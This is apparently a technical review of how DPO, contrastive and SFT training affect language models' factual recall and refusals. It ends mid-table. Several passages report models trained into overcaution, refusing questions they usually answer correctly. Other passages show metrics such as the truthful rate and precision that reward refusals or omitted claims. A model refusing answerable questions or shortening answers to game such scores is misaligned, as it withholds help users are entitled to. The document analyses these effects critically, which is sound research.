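With independent logits, DPO always makes the positive answer more likely, but in real models the positive often becomes less likely even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

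DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when training uses a single prompt and one-word answers. In one experiment, each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The model was first trained with SFT on the preferred words, then with DPO on one prompt, and this was repeated for ten prompts. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the average probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 for every model and word pair.

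This happens because the model computes each word's logit by multiplying a vector h, which represents the text so far, by that word's vector. DPO moves h in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose that "No" is preferred to "Never", and that the word vectors are single numbers, −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The direction is then 1 − 2 = −1, and a step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

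Real word vectors have thousands of entries, but the principle is the same. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-word answers, the preferred word tends to lose more probability when its vector is more closely aligned with the rejected word's. It also tends to lose more when the vectors of other likely words align with the difference between those two vectors.

For longer answers they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors h from which the model predicts each word of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖². To test the score, they sorted preference pairs by it and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with similar scores. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained probability. The number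 of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

Displacement can also make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues sampled two replies to each unsafe request and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

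In the factual counterpart, both answers are correct but worded differently. Yamamoto and Kawahara had planned to use the model's own answers as negatives, but found that about two-thirds of them agreed with the gold answer. They then designed style-debiased DPO for such pairs.

Facts may be especially vulnerable because a question about a capital, for example, has only one correct answer, apart from rewordings. A request for advice has many good replies, so probability lost by one may go to another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct. The losses also extend beyond the training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set became much less likely.

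### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland tracked many types of reply during DPO and found that nearly all of them became less likely, including the preferred ones. They attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of one output moves probability mainly to whichever other output was already the most likely.

Gradient ascent on Belize City shows this effect on a small scale, but the effect is disproportionately large when the negative is already improbable. If the starting probabilities are instead 0.60 for Belmopan, 0.399 for Punta Gorda and 0.001 for Belize City, one gradient ascent step on Belize City raises Belmopan to 0.65 and lowers Punta Gorda to 0.35. Belize City had only 0.001 to lose, so nearly all of Belmopan's gain came from Punta Gorda, the correct answer.

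Ren and Sutherland proved that, for a single prediction, the negative loses probability and the most likely other output gains it. They also say that squeezing tends to be stronger when the model concentrates its probability on few outputs, as pretrained models usually do, and when the negative is unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same danger from "easy negatives" in models that process images and text. In these models, DPO weakens the push on its own, but often not enough.

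In the one-word example, DPO causes no squeezing, because the effects of its two pushes on all other logits cancel. In longer answers, they don't fully cancel. DPO pushes against "City" after "Belize", but it pushes in favour of "Gorda" only after "Punta", so neither push offsets the other.

To observe the effect, Ren and Sutherland trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of replies. At each position in the preferred reply, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next word. During DPO, the total for a reply rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred replies themselves by less, from −130 to −90. DPO made the models much more confident in their existing first choices, whether or not these were good.

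In these experiments, people or other models had written the replies, so many negatives were unlikely from the start. Negatives taken from the answers used to measure mastery are more likely, because the model generated them itself. Some can still be unlikely, so a false answer that appears in six of ten samples is a safer negative than one that appears once in 160. Even a good negative becomes unlikely as training succeeds, so training for too long can bring the problem back.

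Squeezing can also hide a failure to remove a falsehood. Li, Wang and colleagues used NPO to try to make a model forget that a fictitious author writes in English. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then wrote "She mainly writes in English," because probability had moved to another wording of the same claim. Someone who tested only the trained wording would conclude that the model had forgotten the claim.

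### Proposed remedies

Several remedies directly raise the probability of the positive answer. The simplest adds the SFT loss on that answer to the DPO loss, which prevented the fall in refusals in the refusal experiment. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports little decline in the probability of preferred answers with such a term, but has no comparison run without it. The term seems particularly important when the truth starts out very improbable, because Liu and colleagues warn that DPO then lowers the probability of the falsehood further instead of raising that of the truth.

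Filtering the pairs raised refusals more than adding the SFT loss did, when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the decline returned when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is practical when researchers can easily sample more answers. But when each pair carries a different fact, discarding a pair leaves its fact uncorrected.

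Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected replies were no longer unlikely when DPO began. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model was preferred to one with ordinary SFT in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. For facts, this method would mean first teaching the model falsehoods, which makes little sense if it already produces them.

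For unlearning, Li, Wang and colleagues sample the model's other confident answers and suppress those as well. On a test of hazardous knowledge, both their method and NPO brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 58% to 54% with their method and to 44% with NPO. Anyone using their method to correct facts would have to keep true answers out of the suppressed samples.

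Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, changed the penalty behind DPO. The KL divergence sums p_ref · f(t) over all answers, where t = p/p_ref and f(t) = t log t. This sum is smallest when no probability has changed, but f alone is smallest at t = 0.37, and the DPO loss contains only the two answers in the pair. The researchers proved that the same loss also follows from a problem that penalizes changes to only those two answers. If some answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward, the best solutions to this problem leave both answers at 37% or less of their original probability. When the positive is a gold answer, only another wording of the truth should have a reward that high.

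Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1. In effect, it multiplies β by p_ref/p for each answer, so the resistance to further change grows as an answer becomes less likely. They tested it by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Among preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

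GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to those of the original model in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass and 34.7% after four. For SquaredPO, the figures were 50.8% and 51.0%. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but hardly improved on the original model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants, none of which beat ordinary DPO after correcting for multiple tests.

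## A method that sorts facts by how well the model knows them

Adaptive contrastive learning, the method of Li and colleagues, chooses the positive and negative examples for each question based on how well the model knows the answer. Its main score adds correct answers and refusals together, so we need to separate the two to tell what the training achieved.

### Two cut-offs and three classes

Li and colleagues used 90% of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions for training and the rest for validation. They sampled several answers to each question from the model they were about to train. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the gold answer. According to Cheng and colleagues, this check agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA.

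Two cut-offs then divide the questions by mastery. The upper one is the "I know" rate, or IK, and the lower one is the "I don't know" rate, or IDK. A fact is known if its mastery reaches IK, unknown if its mastery is below IDK, and partly known in between.

Each class has its own anchor, positive, and negative text. All three begin with the same question, so the table lists only the answers.

| Class | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
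|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Gold answer | A correct answer from the model | "I don't know", or a false answer from the model |
| Partly known | Gold answer | Gold answer | A false answer from the model |
| Unknown | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | A false answer from the model |

In the main LLaMA experiment, IDK was 0.7. Li and colleagues do not list IK among their settings, but it was probably 1.0, because they discuss that value and also tried an IDK of 0.9. If there are ten samples per question, 1.0 is the only possible value above 0.9. With an IK of 1.0, the model has given no false answers to the questions in the known class, so "I don't know" is the only negative for those questions.

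An IDK of 0.7 is high. In most studies, an unknown fact is one the model almost never gets right, but here the unknown class includes questions it answers correctly six times out of ten. Sampling noise widens the class. A question with a true mastery of 0.8 has a 12% chance of scoring 0.6 or less in ten samples, and training would then teach the model to refuse it.

### Three questions traced through the procedure

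Li and colleagues illustrate the classes with three TriviaQA questions. One asks what high-performance product the German company Recaro makes, another asks what holds the most fresh water on Earth, and the third asks which British bank with a three-letter name split from Lloyds in September 2013. The sampled answers below are invented, with IK at 1.0 and IDK at 0.7.

If the model answers "car seats" to the Recaro question in all ten samples, the fact is classed as known. The anchor, positive and negative each consist of the question followed by a response. The anchor uses the gold answer, "car seats", the positive uses the model's own wording, such as "Recaro makes car seats", and the negative uses "I don't know".

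Suppose the model answers the question about fresh water correctly, with the Antarctic ice sheet, eight times and says Lake Baikal twice. The fact is partly known. The correct answer is both the anchor and the positive, and Lake Baikal is the negative.

For the question about the bank, suppose the model gives the correct answer, "TSB", six times and "RBS" four times. Six out of ten is below the cut-off, so the method treats the fact as unknown. It uses "I don't know" as both the anchor and the positive, and "RBS" as the negative. The training example doesn't include "TSB". Training the model to reply "I don't know" lowers the probability of the true answer as well as the false one.

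If IDK were 0.5, the bank question would be partly known, and training would favour "TSB" over "RBS". So the same six correct answers can lead to opposite training, depending on the cut-off.

### From reworded instructions to wrong answers

The loss comes from *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which had a different aim, to make a model respond the same way when a user rewords an instruction. The anchor was an instruction with an input and the right output. The positive had the same input and output but a reworded instruction, and the negatives had the same instruction but a different input and output. The researchers trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on examples from 25 datasets. On ten language tasks with varied instructions, its accuracy was on average 2.5 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

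Yan and colleagues used the model's internal state at the last token as each text's vector, which worked better than averaging over all tokens. Li and colleagues do the same, so their vectors are taken at the end of the answer. A language model chooses the first word of its answer from the vector at the end of the question, so the contrastive term affects that choice only indirectly, through the parameters that produce both vectors. The full loss also includes the SFT loss on the anchor's answer, which affects the choice of words directly.

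### A push without a pull

The contrastive term is the InfoNCE loss with a single negative. In the experiments on rewording, the anchor and the positive were different texts, so training could draw them together. For partly known and unknown facts, Li and colleagues use the same text for both. A text's similarity to itself is always 1, and no change to the parameters can raise it. (Random noise during training could make the two copies differ slightly, but they mention none.) If s⁻ is the anchor's similarity to the negative and τ is the temperature, the loss simplifies to

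L_ctr = log(1 + e^((s⁻ − 1)/τ))

and only the push away from the negative remains. The SFT term still makes the target answer more likely for these facts, but the contrastive term adds no pull of its own.

The loss also pushes a false answer away only while the network represents it almost identically to the target, because Li and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.01. At that temperature, the loss is 0.69 when the negative's vector points in exactly the same direction as the anchor's, 0.31 when their similarity is 0.99, and 0.007 when it is 0.95. Yan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.05, at which the loss is still 0.31 at a similarity of 0.95.

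For known facts, the pull does have an effect, because the model's own wording usually differs from the gold answer. But their negative, "I don't know", may be too easy. It is very unlike "car seats", so its vector may already be far enough away for the loss to be close to zero. When Yan and colleagues took negatives from unrelated tasks, the contrastive loss soon became small and training improved the model little, so they switched to negatives that resembled the anchor.

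### Floor or ceiling

The full loss adds the contrastive term to the SFT term with a variable weight w:

L = L_SFT + w · L_ctr, where w = max(λ, L_SFT/L_ctr)

Training treats the weight w as a constant at each step, so w scales the update but no gradient flows through it. Both Yan and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe λ as the upper bound of the weight, but the formula they print takes the maximum of λ and another number, which makes λ a lower bound. The formula would have to take the minimum for λ to be an upper bound.

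The difference is large when the contrastive loss is small. The table assumes an SFT loss of 0.5, a temperature of 0.01 and the λ of 1 that Li and colleagues chose. The push is the slope of the weighted contrastive loss with respect to the similarity.

| Similarity to the negative | Contrastive loss | Push if λ is a ceiling | Push if λ is a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 27 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.67 | 50 |
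| 0.90 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 50 |

With a ceiling, the push has almost disappeared by a similarity of 0.95. With a floor, the weight grows as fast as the loss shrinks, so the push weakens only as the SFT loss falls, however far away the negative is.

Yan and colleagues' experiments suggest that their program used a ceiling. They found that with a small λ, the contrastive term had little effect and the model behaved much as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. With a floor, a small λ would have left the weight at L_SFT/L_ctr, which makes the contrastive term as large as the SFT term. Their best λ was 1,000, and performance dropped sharply when they raised it too far. If Li and colleagues also used a ceiling, but at 1 and with a lower temperature, their contrastive term was probably weak for most of the training. If they used the formula as printed, it was strong throughout. They report no experiments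 with other values of λ, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

### Correct answers and correct refusals

Li and colleagues judge the method mainly by the truthful rate, a measure that Cheng and colleagues also use. It is the percentage of all test questions that the model either answers correctly or correctly refuses, meaning that it declines a question it did not know before training. False answers and refusals of questions the model knew both score zero.

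They compared three approaches. In prompting, they told the untrained model to reply "I don't know" if it could not answer. In SFT, they trained it to answer the questions it knew correctly and to refuse the rest. The adaptive method adds the contrastive training. They trained on TriviaQA only, for two passes through the data. They then tested the models with greedy decoding on 11,313 other TriviaQA questions and 3,610 from Natural Questions. All results are percentages of questions.

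| Model and test | Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, TriviaQA | Prompting | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| | SFT | 28.0 | 45.2 | 73.2 |
| | Adaptive | 37.3 | 40.9 | 78.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Natural Questions | Prompting | 19.7 | 41.4 | 61.1 |
| | SFT | 32.8 | 27.5 | 60.3 |
| | Adaptive | 21.8 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Prompting | 50.8 | 5.9 | 56.7 |
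| | SFT | 31.4 | 40.8 | 72.2 |
| | Adaptive | 24.4 | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | Prompting | 23.6 | 20.8 | 44.4 |
| | SFT | 4.8 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| | Adaptive | 9.3 | 67.7 | 77.0 |

The adaptive method has the highest truthful rate in all four tests, but nearly all of its lead over prompting comes from refusing more often. On TriviaQA, LLaMA's truthful rate rises from 66.9% to 78.2%, while its correct answers barely change, from 37.4% to 37.3%. Mistral's truthful rate rises by almost 17 points even though its correct answers fall from 50.8% to 24.4%. On Natural Questions, LLaMA's correct answers rise by 2.1 points and Mistral's fall by 14.3.

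Even the comparison with prompting makes the method look better than it should, because the model already gives fewer correct answers when a prompt invites it to refuse. Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers from the same LLaMA model for each question in a TriviaQA test set of the same size, and all ten were correct for 45% of the questions. The untrained model should therefore get at least about 45% right when the prompt doesn't invite refusals, nearly 8 points more than after adaptive training.

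False answers became rarer. The tables do not list them separately, but the labels allow an estimate. By the ten-out-of-ten rule, LLaMA did not know 55% of the TriviaQA questions. After adaptive training it correctly refused 40.9% of all questions, leaving about 14% that it did not know but answered anyway, some of them correctly. With prompting, the figure was about 25%. LLaMA should rarely give false answers to questions it got right in all ten samples, so these figures are approximate upper limits on its false answers.

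The test questions were not among the training questions, so the scores mostly measure how well the model's training in answering and refusing carries over to facts it was never trained on. They are only weak evidence of whether training consolidated the facts it used. Li and colleagues don't report a direct test of consolidation, which would require sampling answers to the partly known training questions again after training, ideally with new wordings.

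The truthful rate also rewards refusal too much. If a question counts as unknown, refusing it always earns a point, while answering it earns a point only if the answer is right. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, even a question the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown. Cheng and colleagues classed 75% of the Natural Questions test as unknown to LLaMA, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 75% there, above the adaptive method's 67.2%. The two groups' prompting scores for LLaMA agree to within half a point on both tests, so their labels are probably almost the same.

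### The gain over SFT

The adaptive method's best result is its improvement on SFT with LLaMA. SFT made the model overcautious on TriviaQA, cutting its correct answers from 37.4% to 28.0%. The adaptive method brought them back to 37.3%, while correct refusals fell by only 4.3 points. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, it raised correct answers from 32.8% to 37.8%, and correct refusals barely changed, from 41.3% to 41.1%. Mistral's correct answers on Natural Questions also rose, from 4.8% to 9.3%.

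In the other two tests, the adaptive method gave fewer correct answers than SFT, with 24.4% against 31.4% for Mistral on TriviaQA and 21.8% against 32.8% for LLaMA on Natural Questions. So the method does not reliably make a model more willing to answer.

Li and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA test question from both trained LLaMA models. Compared with the SFT model, the adaptive model answered more of the known questions correctly in over seven of the ten samples, and it refused more of the unknown questions that often. It was therefore more consistent as well as better on average. But the comparison leaves out the untrained model, which by definition had answered the known questions correctly in nearly every sample.

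It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the contrast. Li and colleagues class every question below IK as one the model does not know, and train their SFT baseline to refuse it. So the baseline seems to have learned to refuse partly known questions, while the adaptive model learned their gold answers. This difference in targets could increase the number of correct answers even without negative examples. A fairer SFT baseline would train on gold answers for partly known facts and refusals only for unknown ones.

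They trained LLaMA with the losses for some classes set to zero and tested it on TriviaQA.

| Losses used | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 28.7 | 46.0 | 74.7 |
| Unknown | 30.0 | 43.8 | 73.8 |
| Partly known | 36.5 | 39.3 | 75.8 |
| Known and unknown | 26.5 | 47.9 | 74.4 |
| Known and partly known | 32.9 | 45.1 | 78.0 |
| Unknown and partly known | 29.4 | 46.7 | 76.1 |
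| All three | 37.3 | 40.9 | 78.2 |

The loss for partly known facts matters most. On its own it brings correct answers to 36.5%, which is almost the whole gain over SFT. The description of the experiment leaves unclear whether setting this loss to zero removed only its contrastive term, keeping the gold answers as SFT targets, or removed the gold answers too. The contrast explains the gain in the first case, but the change of target may be enough to explain it in the second.

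The loss for known facts had little effect by itself. It pushes the right answer's vector away from "I don't know", which should reduce refusals, but correct refusals were 46.0%, compared with 45.2% for SFT. This is consistent with "I don't know" being too easy a negative.

The losses also combine strangely. Adding the loss for known facts to the one for partly known facts lowers correct answers from 36.5% to 32.9%, and adding the loss for unknown facts instead lowers them to 29.4%. Adding both raises them to 37.3%. Li and colleagues give one result per version, so some of these changes may be due to variation between training runs. The full method's 0.2-point lead over the version without the loss for unknown facts is about 23 questions out of 11,313.

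Other training methods reached similar scores from the same starting model. On TriviaQA, Cheng and colleagues report a truthful rate of 77.9% for DPO combined with a little SFT, with 39.3% correct answers, and 79.0% when a separate scoring model chose the best of ten answers. Their SFT model scored 69.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 60.3% for Li and colleagues' SFT baseline and 67.2% for the adaptive method. Cheng and colleagues trained their SFT model for up to ten passes through the data, compared with two for the baseline, so the baseline may have had too little training.

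### Moving the lower cut-off

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA with three values of IDK. They prefer 0.7 because it gives the highest truthful rate on both tests.

| Test | Measure | IDK of 0.5 | IDK of 0.7 | IDK of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Correct answers | 42.7 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| | Correct refusals | 34.5 | 40.9 | 57.9 |
| | Truthful rate | 77.2 | 78.2 | 73.6 |
| Natural Questions | Correct answers | 29.8 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
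| | Correct refusals | 32.4 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
| | Truthful rate | 62.2 | 67.2 | 63.8 |

Someone who mainly wants correct answers would choose 0.5. On TriviaQA, the model then answers 42.7% of questions correctly, which is 5.4 points more than at 0.7, and its truthful rate is only one point lower. This is also 5.3 points more correct answers than prompting gives, but still below the 45% or more that the untrained model should get right. At 0.9, training teaches the model to refuse questions that it usually answers correctly, and correct answers fall to 15.7%.

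These truthful rates are hard to compare if the cut-off also changes which refusals count as correct. Cheng and colleagues have this problem because they use one cut-off both to choose the training targets and to label the test questions. Li and colleagues use two cut-offs, IK and IDK, and class everything below IK as not known, so changing IDK alone should leave the test labels as they were.

But the reported figures are inconsistent with fixed labels. A refusal is correct only when the model did not know the answer, so the share of correct refusals cannot exceed the share of unknown questions. Under the strictest rule, which counts a question as known only if ten out of ten answers are correct, LLaMA did not know 55% of the TriviaQA questions. Yet at an IDK of 0.9, correct refusals are 57.9%. A lower cut-off for the labels would widen the discrepancy, because fewer questions would count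 as unknown. Either the labels or the way of counting refusals must have been different at an IDK of 0.9. Correct answers are safer to compare because, under the main definition, they count regardless of the question's label.

### Invented subjects and retrieved passages

Two further tests used LLaMA-2-7B. ALCUNA is a set of questions about invented entities, made by altering the attributes of real ones. The model cannot have stored facts about these entities, so refusal is nearly always right. On 1,000 of these questions, the model correctly refused 90.3% with prompting, 96.6% with SFT and 97.3% with the adaptive method. The two trained models differ by only seven questions, too few to favour either. The high score with prompting shows that the model can decline most questions about unfamiliar entities without fine-tuning. Questions about real subjects on which it has learned a plausible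 falsehood are a harder test.

In the other test, the model received Wikipedia passages that a search program had retrieved for each question. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from a collection based on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, and tested the model on them with and without the passages.

| Method | Correct answers without passages | With passages | Truthful rate without passages | With passages |
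|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 47.4 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 68.3 |
| SFT | 60.3 | 66.1 | 62.2 | 69.4 |
| Adaptive | 44.5 | 58.4 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

The adaptive method again has the highest truthful rate, but it has the fewest correct answers both with and without passages. With retrieved passages, its rate of correct answers is 7.7 points lower than SFT's, while its truthful rate is only 1.8 points higher. The model seems to keep refusing as it learned to do on closed-book questions, though refusing makes less sense when the passage may contain the answer.

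Without passages, the SFT model refused only about 10% of the questions in the retrieval test, and about four-fifths of those refusals were wrong. Yet in the main tests it had correctly refused 45.2% of the questions in TriviaQA and 27.5% of those in Natural Questions. The prompts or the mix of questions probably differed, so the retrieval test is weak evidence of how the two kinds of training compare elsewhere.

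All of these tests consist of factual questions. Li and colleagues report no tests of general abilities such as mathematics, reasoning or following complex instructions, so they would have missed any damage to these. Such damage is a real risk, since Yan and colleagues found that too much weight on the contrastive loss harmed the model's ability to generate text, and the weight in the printed formula has no upper limit.

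The results come from LLaMA 2 and the first version of Mistral-7B, both released in 2023, and may not carry over to current models. Calderon and colleagues found that failures of recall make up a larger share of errors in strong models than in small ones. More of a current model's wrong answers may therefore involve facts that training could help it recall, and teaching it to refuse those questions would waste more of its knowledge.

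## Consolidating facts the model already holds

When a model gets a fact right in only some samples, training needs to make its answer more reliable, not add new information. Researchers can't list every such fact, so they usually train on a few thousand questions and test on others to see whether the model gets better at recalling facts in general. How well this works depends heavily on which facts they train on.

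### Which facts are worth training on

Gekhman and colleagues built equal-sized training sets from 12 types of question and varied only the share of facts they had classified as unknown to PaLM 2 using SLiCK. They ran SFT for 50 passes through the data, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. During training, they measured its accuracy on questions outside the training set.

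The model learned the known facts much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on the other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference at that stage. With longer training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on the other questions fell. When half the training examples were unknown, the drop was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

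A simple formula fits the results from all the training sets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning every unknown example in a half-unknown set should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, close to the measured drop. The same pattern appeared, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0, on seven types of question absent from training. Teaching a model where an unfamiliar place is can therefore make it worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns to answer without relevant knowledge, whereas Kaplan and colleagues attribute the errors to forgetting.

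Known facts also differ in how useful they are for training. In a second experiment, one training set had the natural mixture of SLiCK classes, and each of the others contained only one class. The table gives accuracy in percent on all test questions and on two classes of them.

| Trained on | All, at the peak | HighlyKnown, at the peak | MaybeKnown, at the peak | All, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown, after 50 passes |
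|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

The best training examples were the MaybeKnown ones, which the model gets right under some prompts but not others. Compared with HighlyKnown examples, they raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions by almost ten points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. This is probably because the model has little left to learn from HighlyKnown examples. If the right answer already has a probability of 0.95, the cross-entropy loss is only 0.05. When a wrong answer is also likely, training has to strengthen whatever separates the right answer from it, and this seems to help with other questions of the same kind.

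WeaklyKnown examples are riskier. Between the peak and the fiftieth pass, training on them raised accuracy on other WeaklyKnown questions from 8.6% to 17.2%, but accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell by more than 20 points. For SFT, it is therefore best to train on partly known facts and stop at the peak.

Two later studies broadly agree. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that training on well-known facts makes a model more accurate, while training on poorly stored ones makes it fail questions it could otherwise answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that the harm from unknown facts depends on how they are spread across types. As they replaced known facts within a type, accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply once the unknown facts dominated. When a type contained only unknown facts, even a few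 did severe damage, so known facts of the same type seem to offer some protection.

### Answers that mix truth and error

The PaLM 2 experiments used only one model and answers of a few words. Most real training data has longer answers, and a single biography can contain facts from every SLiCK class.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, repeated the test at the level of single claims. They used 3,468 questions and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. A stronger model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each claim that required factual knowledge. Qwen3-4B, the model to be trained, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if Qwen gave a supporting answer to at least two of the five questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. By this rule, Qwen already knew 79% of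 the claims.

They then rewrote the answers so that 100%, 50% or 0% of these claims were known. Each training set contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The trained models wrote biographies of 500 people, and a program checked these against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | True claims in total | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
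| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Going from 50% to 100% known claims in the training answers cut false claims from about 6,500 to 2,500, but it also removed over a third of the true ones because the model refused more often. True claims per biography written rose slightly, from 8.8 to 9.4, perhaps because the model wrote mainly about people on whom it held many facts. All three training sets had the same number of refusals. In the set with 100% known claims, refusals appeared only where too little known material remained for an answer, so the model could learn when to refuse. The answers in the other two sets also contained unknown claims, which blurred the distinction.

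Going from 0% to 50% barely changed the share of true claims, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship. A single score can also be misleading. When Becker and colleagues trained on all the known claims instead of a matched subset, the FActScore for biographies was 76.4, compared with 34.1 for ordinary SFT. FActScore is the average share of an answer's claims that a reference text supports, but this version counted a refusal as fully correct. The model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, so refusals alone accounted for about 50 of the 76 points.

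### Building pairs from long answers

SFT on rewritten answers has no negative examples. Researchers add them by comparing several answers from the same model, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*.

A Llama model with 7 billion parameters first wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split every biography into claims. For example, a biography that described Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1951 gave three claims, about his instrument, birthplace and birth year. A smaller model then checked each claim against Wikipedia, which supports Paris but gives the cello and 1955. Each biography's score was the share of its claims that passed. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the positive example for DPO and the other the negative. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so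 the 296 people gave 13,320 pairs, minus any ties.

The negative may contain many true claims and the positive some false ones, so in such pairs DPO lowers the probability of some true statements and raises that of some false ones. The method relies on these effects cancelling out over many pairs while the difference in accuracy remains.

Both answers come from the model itself, and Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed in *FLAME* why this matters. Giving Llama-2-7B retrieved documents raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. But when they trained the model using DPO, with these biographies as positives and ones written without documents as negatives, its score without documents was 23.5, and false claims per biography rose from 22.0 before any training to 34.9. The retrieved facts were often new to the model, so it probably learned to write detailed biographies without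 knowing the details. When both positives and negatives were chosen from the model's own samples written without documents, the score was 41.6.

Training a model on its own answers can, however, reinforce its mistakes. The full FLAME method also runs SFT on the model's own answers to factual questions, without removing false claims. This helped Llama-2-70B, but Becker and colleagues found it slightly worse than ordinary SFT for Qwen3-4B. The smaller model makes more mistakes for SFT to reinforce.

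### How a model can score better by saying less

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all true, and another makes 20, of which 18 are true. Their precision is 100% and 90%, so the short answer becomes the positive example, even though it contains 13 fewer true claims and avoids only two errors. Training on many such pairs can raise precision without improving the model's recall of any fact, because the model can omit its less certain claims.

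In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before answering open-ended factual questions. Reasoning alone did not make answers more factual, since the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had 10 and 13 points lower precision than comparable models without reasoning training.

Another model wrote 7,000 questions, and Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each. For 3,000 of the questions, they used the most precise answer for SFT. For the other 4,000, they looked for the pair of answers with the largest difference in precision, which had to exceed 10 percentage points. The lengths of the two answers could differ by no more than about 10%. These rules, which would exclude the pair with 5 and 20 claims, left 3,700 pairs for DPO.

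They compared DPO with online reinforcement learning, which scores the model on answers it writes during training. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples four answers to a question and gives each a reward. GRPO then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The positives and negatives therefore change along with the model, whereas the DPO pairs were fixed in advance.

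The table shows averages over six sets of questions. A program called VeriScore split the answers into claims and checked them with Google searches. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more helpful.

| Model | Precision | True claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
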